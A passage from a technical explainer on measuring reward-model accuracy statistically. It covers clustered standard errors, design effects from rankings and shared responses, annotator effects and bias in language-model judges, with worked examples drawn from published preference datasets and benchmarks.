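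The two approaches give different answers when nobody drew a sample. Suppose the developer's staff picked the 500 prompts by hand because they looked instructive, so no prompt had a known chance of selection. Under Abadie and colleagues' approach, the developer could either treat the list as the whole population, which makes the standard error zero, or would have to explain how the list represents a larger population. Under Miller's supposition, the interval is plus or minus 2.3 points, but the unseen population would be whatever prompts the same staff might have picked on another occasion.

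That interval is still worth reporting because it indicates how much the accuracy depends on the particular prompts in the list. A standard error of zero would be useless to someone who plans to use the reward model on other prompts. But the interval doesn't account for bias in the staff's choices. Suppose they preferred tricky prompts, and the reward model is right 88 percent of the time on prompts from ordinary users. Picking more prompts in the same way would narrow the interval around 80 percent without moving it toward 88.

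*GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values with 30 runs per scenario, treats each scenario as one observation and cites both Miller and Abadie and colleagues in support. Its scenarios are purpose-built, so Abadie and colleagues' argument supports that choice only if the scenarios represent a larger set. If the claim were only about these 225 scenarios, the 30 runs would be legitimate repeated measurements, because only the model's answers could vary. But a claim about a model's cultural values has to hold in other situations too, so treating each scenario as one observation makes sense.

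*scBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on analyzing gene activity in single cells, justifies its error bars differently. It runs each model three times on each of 394 tasks, averages the three results and treats the 394 averages as independent, on the grounds that the tasks use different datasets and prompts. These differences are a good reason to expect little correlation between tasks, but they don't establish which larger set of tasks the 394 represent.

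### Weighting by row or by prompt

Every *scBench* task has the same number of runs, so averaging within tasks first leaves the overall accuracy unchanged. When prompts have different numbers of rows, averaging within prompts first can change the overall accuracy.

Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts with 36 pairs each, on which a reward model is 85 percent accurate, and 400 prompts with 6 pairs each, on which it is 70 percent accurate. It gets 3,060 of the first 3,600 rows right and 1,680 of the other 2,400, so its accuracy per row is 4,740/6,000, or 79 percent. If every prompt counts equally, its accuracy is 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 70, or 73 percent. In general, for prompts with mⱼ rows and accuracy pⱼ,

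accuracy per row − accuracy per prompt = Cov(mⱼ, pⱼ) / (mean of mⱼ)

The two figures agree if the number of rows is unrelated to accuracy.

Clustering the standard errors by prompt doesn't remove this difference. With a correlation of 0.3 within prompts of each kind, accuracy per row is 79 percent, plus or minus 2.8 points, and accuracy per prompt is 73 percent, plus or minus 2.5 points, so the intervals don't overlap. Adding thousands of prompts in the same proportions would narrow both intervals but leave the six-point gap, because the two figures describe different populations. The developer therefore has to choose the weights before computing the variance.

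Accuracy per prompt is usually the better choice for a claim about new prompts. The number of pairs per prompt often depends on how many responses the developer generated (nine responses give 36 pairs and four give 6), which may be unrelated to how often users send such prompts. Accuracy per row is more suitable if a prompt has many rows because many users asked it. If the developer knows the actual mix of prompts, it can weight the accuracies by that mix instead. For instance, if half of users' prompts resembled the 100 with many pairs, the relevant accuracy would be 77.5 percent.

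The difference is smaller in a recent study of real preference data. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, compared ways of training reward models on 22,561 pairs from 12,554 prompts, or about 1.8 pairs per prompt. They averaged the outcomes within each prompt and weighted all prompts equally. For 18 reward models trained on ordinary labels, they also reported accuracy per pair, which was 0.8 to 1.2 points higher in every case. One model scored 74.32 percent per pair and 73.36 percent per prompt. These models were therefore somewhat more accurate on prompts with more pairs.

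A gap of this size could mislead someone comparing results across papers. Lin and colleagues treat two accuracies as equivalent if the interval for their difference lies within one point either way, and switching from one weighting to the other can move a score by about one point. The weighting also slightly affects comparisons within the study. The standard Bradley-Terry models lead those trained with a method called APLOT by an average of 0.85 points when every pair counts equally and 1.10 points when every prompt counts equally.

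Lin and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts 50,000 times, which keeps all the pairs from a prompt together. They also resampled the training runs, because they were comparing training methods and a new run of the same method would produce a slightly different reward model. Their target population therefore includes future training runs as well as new prompts, although they had only three runs of each method to estimate the variation between runs.

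## Several comparisons from one prompt

The dataset that Lin and colleagues used has about 1.8 pairs per prompt. Other collection methods give six, nine or even 36, and many of them put the same response into several pairs. A shared prompt and a shared response can each make a reward model's mistakes cluster.

### Rankings, conversations and grids

An annotator who ranks K responses to a prompt produces K(K − 1)/2 rows, one for each pair. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) sped up data collection for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, by having labelers rank four to nine responses at a time. Each prompt therefore gave between 6 and 36 rows. The reward model's training set had about 33,000 prompts, which implies roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million rows.

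A single conversation can also produce several rows. For the HH-RLHF dataset, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a language model that offered two responses at each turn. The worker picked one and the conversation continued from there, giving about four comparisons per conversation. The prompt for each row is the whole conversation so far, so the prompts all differ, but each contains the ones before it. Grouping rows by exact prompt text would therefore put each row in its own cluster.

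*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether style misleads reward models. Each prompt has one good response and one bad one, and each response comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every good version with every bad version gives nine rows per prompt. Three rows are easy because the good response has the more attractive style, three are hard because the bad response has it, and in the other three the styles match. The benchmark's table lists 129 prompts on chat, 441 on safety, 529 on mathematics and 228 on coding, which makes 1,327 prompts and 11,943 rows.

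### Overfitting in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, learning details of the training rows that didn't help on new ones. They attributed this to the strong correlation between pairs from the same ranking. In a ranking of nine, every response appears in eight pairs, so the model may get eight separate updates from the same text in one pass. Their reward models tended to overfit when trained beyond one pass, and repeating responses within a pass had much the same effect.

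Ouyang and colleagues solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together as a single item in a training batch. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and all 36 margins are computed from those scores. The training objective averages over each prompt's pairs, so a prompt with 36 pairs has no more weight than a prompt with 6. They report that this saved computation and greatly improved validation accuracy and log loss, but they don't give figures for the improvement.

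They also split their data by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and validation sets. Splitting individual rows at random would put pairs from the same ranking in both sets. The reward model would then be tested on responses it had trained on, and its measured accuracy could be too high and its error bars too narrow.

The overfitting suggests that the 36 rows from a ranking of nine responses contain much less information than 36 unrelated rows, but we can't use it to determine ρ on a test set.

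### Common difficulty and recurring responses

A reward model that misreads a difficult prompt may misjudge every pair of responses to it, including pairs that have no response in common.

Rows from one prompt can also be related because they contain the same response, whose score enters each comparison. Liu and colleagues give an example with three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A reward model scored the correct description 4.48, a wrong description that differs by one word 4.47, and a longer wrong one 4.66. The correct description wins one comparison and loses the other. Lowering its score by 0.02 would make it lose both, and raising it by 0.2 would make it win both.

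A developer can avoid using the same response in several pairs by generating two new responses for every pair. This doesn't help with a difficult prompt, where the only remedy is to add other prompts.

A standard error clustered by prompt accounts for both problems, because rows that share a response also share its prompt. It's still useful to know how much dependence the recurring responses alone create, since this follows largely from how the developer formed the pairs.

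### Margins that share a response

The derivation below illustrates the error in margins with a simple model, in which a reward model's score for response i is the response's true quality plus an error eᵢ, and the errors are independent with the same variance σ². A margin is the difference between two scores, so its error has variance 2σ².

If two rows share a chosen response or share a rejected response, that response's error enters both margins with the same sign, so the margins have covariance σ² and correlation +1/2. If a response is chosen in one row and rejected in the other, its error enters with opposite signs and the correlation is −1/2. Margins with no response in common are uncorrelated.

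For a full ranking, number the responses from 1 (the best) to K (the worst). Response k is the chosen one in K − k pairs and the rejected one in k − 1 pairs, so the sum of all the margins contains its error K + 1 − 2k times. The variance of the sum is

σ² Σ(K + 1 − 2k)² = σ²K(K² − 1)/3

If the K(K − 1)/2 margins were independent, their sum would have variance K(K − 1)σ². Dividing the first variance by the second gives

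design effect = (K + 1)/3

The design effect is 1.67 for a ranking of four responses and 3.33 for a ranking of nine, so the 6 rows from the first are equivalent to 3.6 independent rows, and the 36 rows from the second to 10.8. For long rankings, the effective number of rows grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses, although the number of pairs grows with its square.

Rankings are still worthwhile because, under this model, a full ranking of nine responses is worth more than twice as much as the four separate pairs they could form. But it is a mistake to count the ranking as 36 independent comparisons.

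In a three-by-three grid, the good versions are always chosen and the bad versions always rejected, so no correlations are negative. Each margin shares its chosen response with two others and its rejected response with another two. The design effect is therefore 1 + 4 × 1/2, or 3, and the nine rows have an effective sample size of three. The average of all nine margins equals the average of the three in which the styles match, because both equal the average good score minus the average bad score. Liu and colleagues included the other six rows to show how much style affects the reward model, but those rows don't make the average margin more precise.

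A design effect of 3 is probably too low for RM-Bench. The three versions of a response are rewrites of one text, so a reward model that overrates one version may well overrate them all. If the errors of two versions have correlation c, and errors for good and bad responses are independent, the design effect is 3(1 + 2c). This is 6 when c is 0.5 and 9 when c is 1, in which case the nine rows give only as much information as one.

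Common difficulty can be added to the same model. Suppose each prompt shifts all its margins up or down by the same random amount, and this shift accounts for a share w of the variance of a single margin. With m pairs from a full ranking, the design effect is

wm + (1 − w)(K + 1)/3

If w is 0.1, the design effect is 2.1 for a ranking of four and 6.6 for a ranking of nine. If each of the six pairs from the ranking of four used new responses, the design effect would be 1.5. A small shared difficulty matters more in long rankings because it affects every pair, whereas each response appears in only some of them.

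### From margins to accuracy

These figures don't apply directly to reward-model accuracy, which depends only on whether each margin is positive. All errors big enough to reverse a comparison count equally, and this changes the correlations.

The effect is easiest to calculate for a reward model that scores responses at random. Suppose annotators preferred A to both B and C. The model gets both rows right if A has the highest of the three scores, which happens one third of the time. Independent guesses would both be right one quarter of the time. The correlation between the outcomes is (1/3 − 1/4)/(1/4), or 1/3, compared with 1/2 for the margins. If annotators instead preferred A to B and B to C, the model gets both rows right only if the scores fall in that order. This has probability 1/6, so the correlation is −1/3.

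Summing these correlations over a full ranking gives a design effect of (2K + 5)/9 for the accuracy of a model that guesses. The design effect for the three-by-three grid is 1 + 4 × 1/3, or 2.33.

| Design | Rows per prompt | Design effect for average margin | Design effect for accuracy when guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of 4 | 6 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| Ranking of 6 | 15 | 2.33 | 1.89 |
| Ranking of 9 | 36 | 3.33 | 2.56 |
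| Three-by-three grid | 9 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

In the fictional test set, the six rows for each prompt could come from a ranking of four responses. For a guessing model, the overlap in responses between rows would then produce an average correlation of 0.44/5, or about 0.09. The earlier examples assumed a ρ of 0.3 within prompts, which would probably also require the rows for a prompt to be similarly difficult.

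The correlations change again when the model is better than guessing. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and the model is right on each of two rows 80 percent of the time. A margin correlation of +1/2 then becomes an outcome correlation of about 0.29, while −1/2 becomes about −0.20, so the negative correlations cancel less of the positive ones.

Rows from the same prompt also differ in difficulty. The best and worst responses in a ranking are usually easier to tell apart than two neighbors. Suppose a reward model is right on 90 percent of the easy rows in a grid, 75 percent of the normal rows and 45 percent of the hard ones, for an overall accuracy of 70 percent. The naive formula gives a variance per row of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. But every prompt contributes three rows of each type, so the mix of difficulties is fixed, and the correct figure is the average of the variances within each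 type, 0.175. The naive variance is therefore 20 percent too large before any allowance for correlation. This calculation would not apply to a dataset that drew easy and hard rows at random.

A developer therefore can't get the design effect for accuracy from K alone, though the formulas indicate roughly how much dependence recurring responses create.

### Resampling contexts and papers

One way to measure the effect is to compute an interval twice, first by resampling individual pairs and then by resampling whole groups of pairs. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Proves You Wrong* for Lit2Test, a benchmark of how well language models propose research. They assembled 200 contexts, each containing four related machine-learning papers. Four language models each proposed an experiment for every context, which gave six pairs of proposals per context and 1,200 in total. Another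 language model judged each pair twice, with the proposals in opposite orders. The team counted the two verdicts as one outcome and excluded 250 pairs on which the judge didn't pick the same winner both times.

They then estimated each model's strength with the Bradley-Terry formula. Resampling contexts instead of pairs made the 95 percent intervals for the four strengths 11, 20, 22 and 27 percent wider, equivalent to design effects between about 1.2 and 1.6. The order of the four models stayed the same in all 10,000 resamples, as expected, because neighboring models were at least 0.5 apart in estimated strength and the wider intervals extended only about 0.15 either way.

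Using the same proposal in several pairs could explain most of this widening. Difficulty common to all four models largely cancels out of the ranking, because a context can't make every model beat the others. However, each model's single proposal appears in three pairs. If the models were evenly matched and each proposal had its own independent error, the outcomes of those three pairs would have correlations of 1/3, and the interval for the model's strength would be 29 percent wider. The measured figures are slightly lower, but the comparison is rough because the models were far from evenly matched. It also concerns the strength of the models that wrote the proposals, whereas reward-model accuracy would depend on common difficulty as well.

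Dependence can be much stronger when each item appears in many more pairs. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems that review scientific papers write more comments on weaker papers. For each of four measures of quality, such as citations and reviewers' scores, it paired every paper in a low-quality group with every paper in a high-quality group. The smaller test had ten papers in each group, which gave 400 pairs from 74 different papers. The best system wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83 percent of pairs, counting ties as half.

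If the 400 pairs were independent, the interval would be about 79 to 87 percent. Nguyen and colleagues resampled papers instead of pairs, reasoning that treating each pair as a separate trial would overstate precision. Their interval is 73 to 91 percent, nearly two and a half times as wide. The design effect is therefore about 6, so the 400 pairs are equivalent to about 67 independent ones.

The larger test had 30 papers in each group and 3,600 pairs, which was three times as many papers and nine times as many pairs as the smaller test. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the underlying model, the same review system had an interval of 48 to 74 percent on the smaller test and 54 to 69 percent on the larger one. If the pairs had been independent, the interval would have been a third as wide on the larger test. It narrowed by a factor of only about 1.7, as expected from three times as much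 data, which matches the increase in papers.

Even these intervals may be slightly too narrow. The procedure draws papers separately for each measure of quality, so it treats a paper that appears under two measures as two unrelated papers. The groups in the larger test have 240 places but contain only 197 different papers.

The papers in this study correspond to the responses in a ranking. A response normally appears only in pairs for its own prompt, so a developer can keep all its pairs together by resampling prompts. But this study pairs every paper in a low-quality group with every paper in the matching high-quality group. That leaves no small separate clusters to resample, so Nguyen and colleagues had to resample the papers themselves.

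### Variation between prompts in ratings and scores

Some studies measure how much ratings vary between prompts, which sounds like ρ but can be very different. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports the intraclass correlation between the helpfulness ratings of responses to the same prompt in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two predecessors of HelpSteer3. It was 0.26 (interval 0.20 to 0.33) for the 378 prompts in HelpSteer's validation set with exactly four responses. In HelpSteer2, it was −0.01 across the 519 validation prompts and 0.02 across 10,160 training prompts.

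This difference matters when estimating the average rating. The 1,512 HelpSteer ratings have a design effect of 1 + 3 × 0.26, or 1.78, which makes them equivalent to about 849 independent ratings. The HelpSteer2 ratings need almost no correction. The two datasets differ in where the responses came from, who rated them and how, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski couldn't tell which of these caused the difference. One person rated each response in HelpSteer, while HelpSteer2 combines several people's ratings. Adjusting HelpSteer's correlation of 0.26 for noise in individual ratings would raise it to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable a single rating is, so noise doesn't explain why it is higher than HelpSteer2's.

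Neither figure can be used as ρ for reward-model accuracy. Accuracy compares responses to the same prompt, so anything that raises or lowers all their ratings together doesn't change which one is better. HelpSteer2's near-zero figure also doesn't rule out prompts on which a reward model does badly.

The same applies to a reward model's scores. For six reward models on the HelpSteer2 validation set, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that between 34 and 64 percent of the variance in scores lay between prompts, even though the human ratings showed almost no such variation. Bradley-Terry training allows this because it constrains only the differences between scores for the same prompt. If a developer added ten points to every score for half of the prompts, nearly all the variance would lie between prompts, but the reward model would get the same rows right and wrong. Its accuracy, ρ and effective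 sample size would therefore not change.

### One row per prompt in Chatbot Arena

Prompts rarely repeat on Chatbot Arena, the public comparison site. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* took each pair of chatbots with at least 200 decisive votes and grouped the pair's votes by question ID. More than 99.9 percent of the groups contained a single vote, and only one group contained two. Keeping only the first vote for each question changed the margin between two chatbots by at most 0.07 percentage points.

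We can't estimate ρ within prompts from data with one row per prompt. The study also reports that results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts in Arena as in MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with several votes each. But a prompt with one vote has a win rate of either 0 or 100 percent, so the Arena figure probably includes much of the randomness in individual votes, and it is a poor basis for predicting what would happen if Arena collected six votes per prompt.

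Counting question IDs also misses some repetition. If the site assigns an ID to each submission, two visitors who ask the same question, in identical or slightly different words, will have different IDs, so removing repeated IDs would keep both rows. Ouyang and colleagues compared the text itself and removed prompts that shared a long opening passage.

The count also covers one pair of chatbots at a time. That is appropriate for deciding which of the two is better, but a reward-model test would normally pool votes from many pairs. A question that appeared once for each of ten pairs would look unique within each pair but form a cluster of ten rows in the pooled test set. The developer should count repeats after pooling, using the text of the prompt as well as its ID.

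Even if every question in the pooled set is unique, one visitor may have asked dozens of them and judged the answers. Those judgments would all reflect that visitor's tastes, but grouping by prompt would put them in separate groups.

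## The same annotators judging many rows

Paid annotators often judge hundreds of rows each. A reward model that scores long answers highly will tend to agree with an annotator who likes long answers, row after row, whatever the prompts are about. It will disagree just as consistently with an annotator who prefers short answers.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset, gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people prefer a reply that affirms the user's faith, while others prefer a secular one. A reward model that favors secular replies would agree with one group and disagree with the other on nearly every prompt like this.

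The same project asked about 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. It averaged each person's choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from security to self-expression. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each average covers at most 20 choices. The team had also picked responses that would bring out differences in values. Annotators probably differ less on ordinary prompts, and hardly at all on arithmetic.

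### Several labels per row

Having several people label each row makes the labels less noisy. Suppose each annotator has a 75 percent chance of choosing the response that most people would prefer, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three annotators then picks the popular response 84 percent of the time, and a majority vote of five does so 90 percent of the time. A reward model that picks the popular response 85 percent of the time would agree with 67.5 percent of single labels, 74 percent of three-person votes and 78 percent of five-person votes, if its mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes.

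Extra labels don't always come from extra people. If the same three people label all 3,000 rows, their majority votes are less noisy than one person's choices, but every row still reflects those three people's tastes. If 3,000 people labeled one row each instead, the labels would be noisier, but no two rows would share an annotator.

Large projects such as HelpSteer3-Preference can combine both approaches. Community Alignment has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, and more than 2,500 of its response sets have judgments from at least ten people each. This overlap helps researchers tell whether a reward model's errors are tied to a particular person's judgments or to a difficult prompt.

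Annotators' inconsistent choices also need to be distinguished from their stable tastes. When participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged pairs a second time, they made the same choice in 34 of 46 cases where they had marked a strong preference, but in only 17 of 29 where they had marked a slight one. If these reversals are independent across rows, they lower a reward model's accuracy without making one person's rows correlated.

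### A model with an annotator effect

Let Yᵢⱼ equal 1 if the reward model agrees with annotator j's label on row i, and 0 if not. A simple model is

Yᵢⱼ = p + aⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where p is the average agreement rate across all annotators of interest, aⱼ is the amount by which annotator j's rate differs from that average, and eᵢⱼ is the remaining variation between rows. If ρ is the correlation between two rows with the same annotator, aⱼ has variance ρp(1 − p) and eᵢⱼ accounts for the rest of the outcome's variance.

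With J annotators who label equal numbers of the n rows, and no other grouping, the variance of the measured accuracy is

ρp(1 − p)/J + (1 − ρ)p(1 − p)/n

The first term contains the annotator effects and depends only on the number of annotators, so more rows from the same people shrink only the second term.

The table below applies this to a reward model with 80 percent accuracy and an assumed ρ of 0.01. ρ would have this value if the model agreed with half of the annotators 84 percent of the time and with the other half 76 percent of the time.

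| Annotators | Rows each | Total rows | Effective sample size | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 120 | 3,000 | 1,370 | ± 2.1 points |
| 25 | 1,200 | 30,000 | 2,309 | ± 1.6 points |
| 250 | 12 | 3,000 | 2,703 | ± 1.5 points |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 | ± 1.4 points |

A developer with 25 annotators and 3,000 rows would gain slightly more by spreading the same work over 250 people than by asking the original 25 for ten times as many labels. Beyond 250 annotators, adding more people makes little difference.

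### When a few people do most of the work

The formula above assumes that everyone labels the same number of rows, but crowdwork is often much less even. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and evaluated only the most prolific, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data. Anthropic judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and continued to work with those it selected. The pool later changed and Anthropic also hired through Upwork, so the 80 percent figure may not hold for the finished dataset.

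These workers wrote the user's side of each conversation and also chose between the responses. One worker's rows may therefore share topics and a writing style as well as a taste in answers. This could make ρ larger than in a project that assigns prompts to annotators at random.

If annotator j labels a share sⱼ of the rows, the first term of the variance becomes ρp(1 − p)Σsⱼ². The effective number of annotators is the number of equally busy people who would give the same variance:

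effective number of annotators = 1 / Σsⱼ²

Economists use the same sum of squared shares, known as the Herfindahl index, to measure how far a few firms dominate a market.

For Anthropic's early data, suppose that the 20 busiest workers each had a 4 percent share and that another 200 people split the remaining 20 percent equally. The sum of the squared shares is 20 × 0.04² + 200 × 0.001², or 0.0322, so the effective number of annotators is about 31. The other 200 people barely affect this figure, which could not have exceeded 31.25 even if thousands had shared the last 20 percent.

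The effective number would be lower if the 20 had contributed unequal shares. If one person had produced 20 percent of the data and the other 19 had evenly split 60 percent, it would be about 17.

The average cluster size m̃ in the design-effect formula equals n divided by the effective number of annotators. If 220 people judge a test set of 3,000 rows and the effective number of annotators is 31, m̃ is about 97, although the mean is fewer than 14 rows per person. With ρ at 0.01, the effective sample size is about 1,530. It would be about 2,660 if the 220 people had shared the work equally.

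A developer might respond by capping the number of rows from each annotator. A cap of 30 would cut the test set to 1,200 rows and raise the effective number of annotators from 31 to 73. The effective sample size would fall from about 1,530 to 1,040 if ρ is 0.01, but rise from about 280 to 470 if ρ is 0.1. A cap therefore improves precision only if annotators differ a lot, and it also changes whose preferences the accuracy figure represents.

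For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, so the effective number of annotators was at most about 40. If ρ is 0.01, a test set labeled by 40 people has an effective sample size of at most 4,000, however many rows they label. For Community Alignment's 3,603 annotators, the same calculation gives a limit of about 360,000, or somewhat less because some annotators labeled far more rows than others. A few thousand rows drawn at random from that dataset would include only one or two from most annotators, so this correction would usually be small.

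### Annotators the reward model hasn't seen

A small pool of annotators can also make a reward model look more accurate than it would be for other people. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by splitting their labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating so that each group was left out once, with three training runs per split. The reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had trained on with 72.4 percent accuracy (plus or minus 0.4), and those of the labelers left out with 69.6 percent (plus or minus 0.9).

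A developer who tests only on labelers from the training pool will get an accuracy close to 72.4 percent. Collecting more rows or clustering by annotator changes the width of the interval but doesn't correct the 2.8-point difference. To estimate accuracy for new labelers, the developer has to test on people whose choices the reward model hasn't learned from.

The new labelers' interval should also account for their small number. If accuracy varied between labelers with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.01 at this accuracy, that variation alone would add an uncertainty of plus or minus 1.4 points to an average over 40 labelers.

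The labelers may have had different tastes even though the drop was only 2.8 points. A reward model gives each response one score, whoever is judging, so it can only learn a compromise between its labelers. Suppose half the people in every group prefer religious replies and half prefer secular ones. The reward model would be as accurate on unfamiliar groups as on familiar ones, but its accuracy could differ sharply between individuals.

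Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate set of labelers who produced no training data. These labelers came from the same vendors but did not take the screening test that the training labelers had passed. They agreed with one another 77.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for the training labelers. These figures measure agreement between people, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracies from the five-group test.

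Bai and colleagues found a larger difference between crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers. On about 320 test rows, the researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63 percent of the time on average. The largest reward model, which was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, matched them more often than it matched the researchers' choices. Bai and colleagues suspected that these rows were unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set. Even so, the result suggests that a reward model's accuracy can depend on whether crowdworkers or company staff label the test rows.

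*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* trained and tested its reward model on 291 pairs for which participants had expressed a strong preference, and never put one participant's pairs in both the training and test sets. The model's accuracy of 72.8 percent therefore already applies to unfamiliar annotators. Its interval probably needs only a small correction for annotator effects, because each person judged at most 15 pairs in the main study. With ρ at 0.01, the design effect could not exceed 1.14. The true ρ could be higher, because participants judged responses to their own queries, based on their own memories.

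### What annotator records can reveal

All the calculations above use an assumed ρ. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a September 2026 proposal for auditing preference data, states that the correlation among RLHF annotators "has not been directly measured". That correlation is between different workers who share a vendor or region, with one label from each, whereas the ρ in this section is the correlation between rows from one person.

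The audit proposal gives an effective sample size of about 48 for 1,000 workers in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within groups. Each worker in this example contributes one label, so clustering by worker would not change the error bars, and the analyst would have to cluster by vendor or region.

The proposal also illustrates how much bias strained working conditions could cause. If 20 percent of labels come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response, the overall preference for it rises by 3 points.

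A test set labeled by the same workforce may not reveal this bias. The reward model learns the shifted preference from its training labels, and the test labels have the same shift, so the model's measured accuracy could even go up.

Measuring ρ within annotators is fairly easy with annotator IDs. In the fictional test set, if the reward model's true accuracy were the same for all 25 annotators, its measured accuracies for them would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.7 points. A ρ of 0.01 would raise this to about 5.4 points. The comparison has to account for differences in the prompts that people judged. It can't be made with many datasets, and the audit proposal notes that IDs are not reliably available.

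Some analyses that use annotator IDs address a similar question but measure other outcomes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 44 cases from the PRISM dataset in which one person had rated the same response to the same prompt on different occasions and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The average difference was 35.0 points when they weighted cases equally and 33.2 when they weighted annotators equally. They also sorted the cases into four types, and within each type the choice of weighting changed the average by less than a point.

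This comparison shows whether annotators with more cases had larger or smaller differences than the others, but it doesn't measure the correlation between one annotator's cases. The two averages could match exactly even if each annotator's cases were nearly identical and the effective sample size was therefore far lower than 44.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report variances from which we can calculate a correlation. For PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, they calculated the ratio of how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, to how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. This gave 2,216 ratios from 97 people. After allowing for age, politics and other characteristics, the variance was 0.008 between annotators, 0.036 between themes and 0.026 for everything else. Annotators accounted for about 11 percent of the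 remaining variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.11 between one person's ratios on two different themes.

The correlation for reward-model accuracy could be higher or lower than 0.11. But in a preference dataset where each person labels 120 rows, a correlation of 0.11 would be serious, because the design effect would be about 14.

In the same data, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. This suggests that removing unreliable annotators would make the labels stricter as well as less noisy.

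Annotator effects can also be strong in one kind of data and weak in another. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) uses response times to estimate how strongly people prefer one response to another, since quick choices often indicate strong preferences. Some people are faster than others, so the method compares each person's response times only with that person's other times. Differences in speed could make one annotator's response times highly correlated without affecting how often a reward model agrees with that annotator.

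### One language model labeling every row

When one language model labels an entire test set, the effective number of annotators is 1. This is the case for Franzone and colleagues' legal benchmark, where one model's judgements determined all 1,220 labels.

Annotator effects add no uncertainty if the accuracy figure describes agreement with that judge only, but for a claim about other judges, the full annotator variance remains however many rows the judge labels. With ρ at 0.01 and an accuracy of 80 percent, this variance contributes plus or minus 7.8 points and limits the effective sample size to at most 100. We can't check the 0.01 value from these labels, because estimating the variation between judges requires more than one judge.

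Uncertainty about other judges may matter less than the difference between this judge and people. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared responses that drew on a user's stored memories with responses that did not. On the 291 pairs with strong preferences, participants chose the response with memories 45.0 percent of the time, but a judge based on GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2 percent. A reward model that always preferred the response with memories would therefore score 67.2 percent on the judge's labels, with a naive interval of only plus or minus 5.4 points, but 45.0 percent on the participants' labels.

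Asking the judge again with the responses in the opposite order didn't raise its agreement with participants, which was 58.1 percent with one order and 57.9 percent with both orders combined. Repeated verdicts can remove the effects of presentation order and randomness, but the judge still preferred responses with memories.

Adding a different judge helps less if both make the same kind of mistake. Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model, chose the response with memories 81.1 percent of the time when it could see them. Its agreement with participants was 52.9 percent. Together with the figures for the GPT-5.2 judge, these percentages determine the direction of each evaluator's errors:

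| Evaluator | Wrongly chose the response with memories | Wrongly chose the response without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 judge | 32 percent of pairs | 10 percent of pairs |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 42 percent of pairs | 6 percent of pairs |

The study doesn't report how often both evaluators were wrong about the same pair, but we can estimate it roughly from the table. Suppose their errors were unrelated once we know which response the participant chose. Both would still be wrong on about 26 percent of pairs, compared with 20 percent if their errors were completely independent. This gives a correlation of about 0.23, which comes entirely from their common preference for responses with memories, and any other shared weakness would raise it.

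A majority vote could make this bias worse. When participants preferred the response without memories, the GPT-5.2 judge disagreed with them about 58 percent of the time. If three judges each erred independently at that rate, their majority would be wrong about 63 percent of the time. Voting helps only on the kinds of rows where each judge is right more than half the time.

A judge's error rate can also vary across a test set. The Community Alignment project used a GPT-4o-based judge to decide which of two responses better expressed a given value. On responses the researchers had already labeled, its accuracy ranged from 80 to 91 percent, depending on the language and the scale of values. If a developer used such a judge to label rows in all five languages, the errors could be concentrated in one or two languages.

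A modest sample of human labels can be enough to detect a large bias in a judge. The 22-point gap between the GPT-5.2 judge and the participants, measured on 291 pairs, has an interval of about plus or minus 7 points if the pairs are independent. Thousands more labels from the judge alone would not have revealed the gap.

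## Rows that descend from a common source

Two rows with different prompts and different annotators can still be closely related if a developer made both from the same material. A row's lineage is the record of the prompt or template it came from, the models that wrote its responses and the earlier datasets that contained it. An analyst can use this record to estimate the effective sample size. Without it, analysts usually look for rows with similar text, which is less reliable.

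### Kinds of common source

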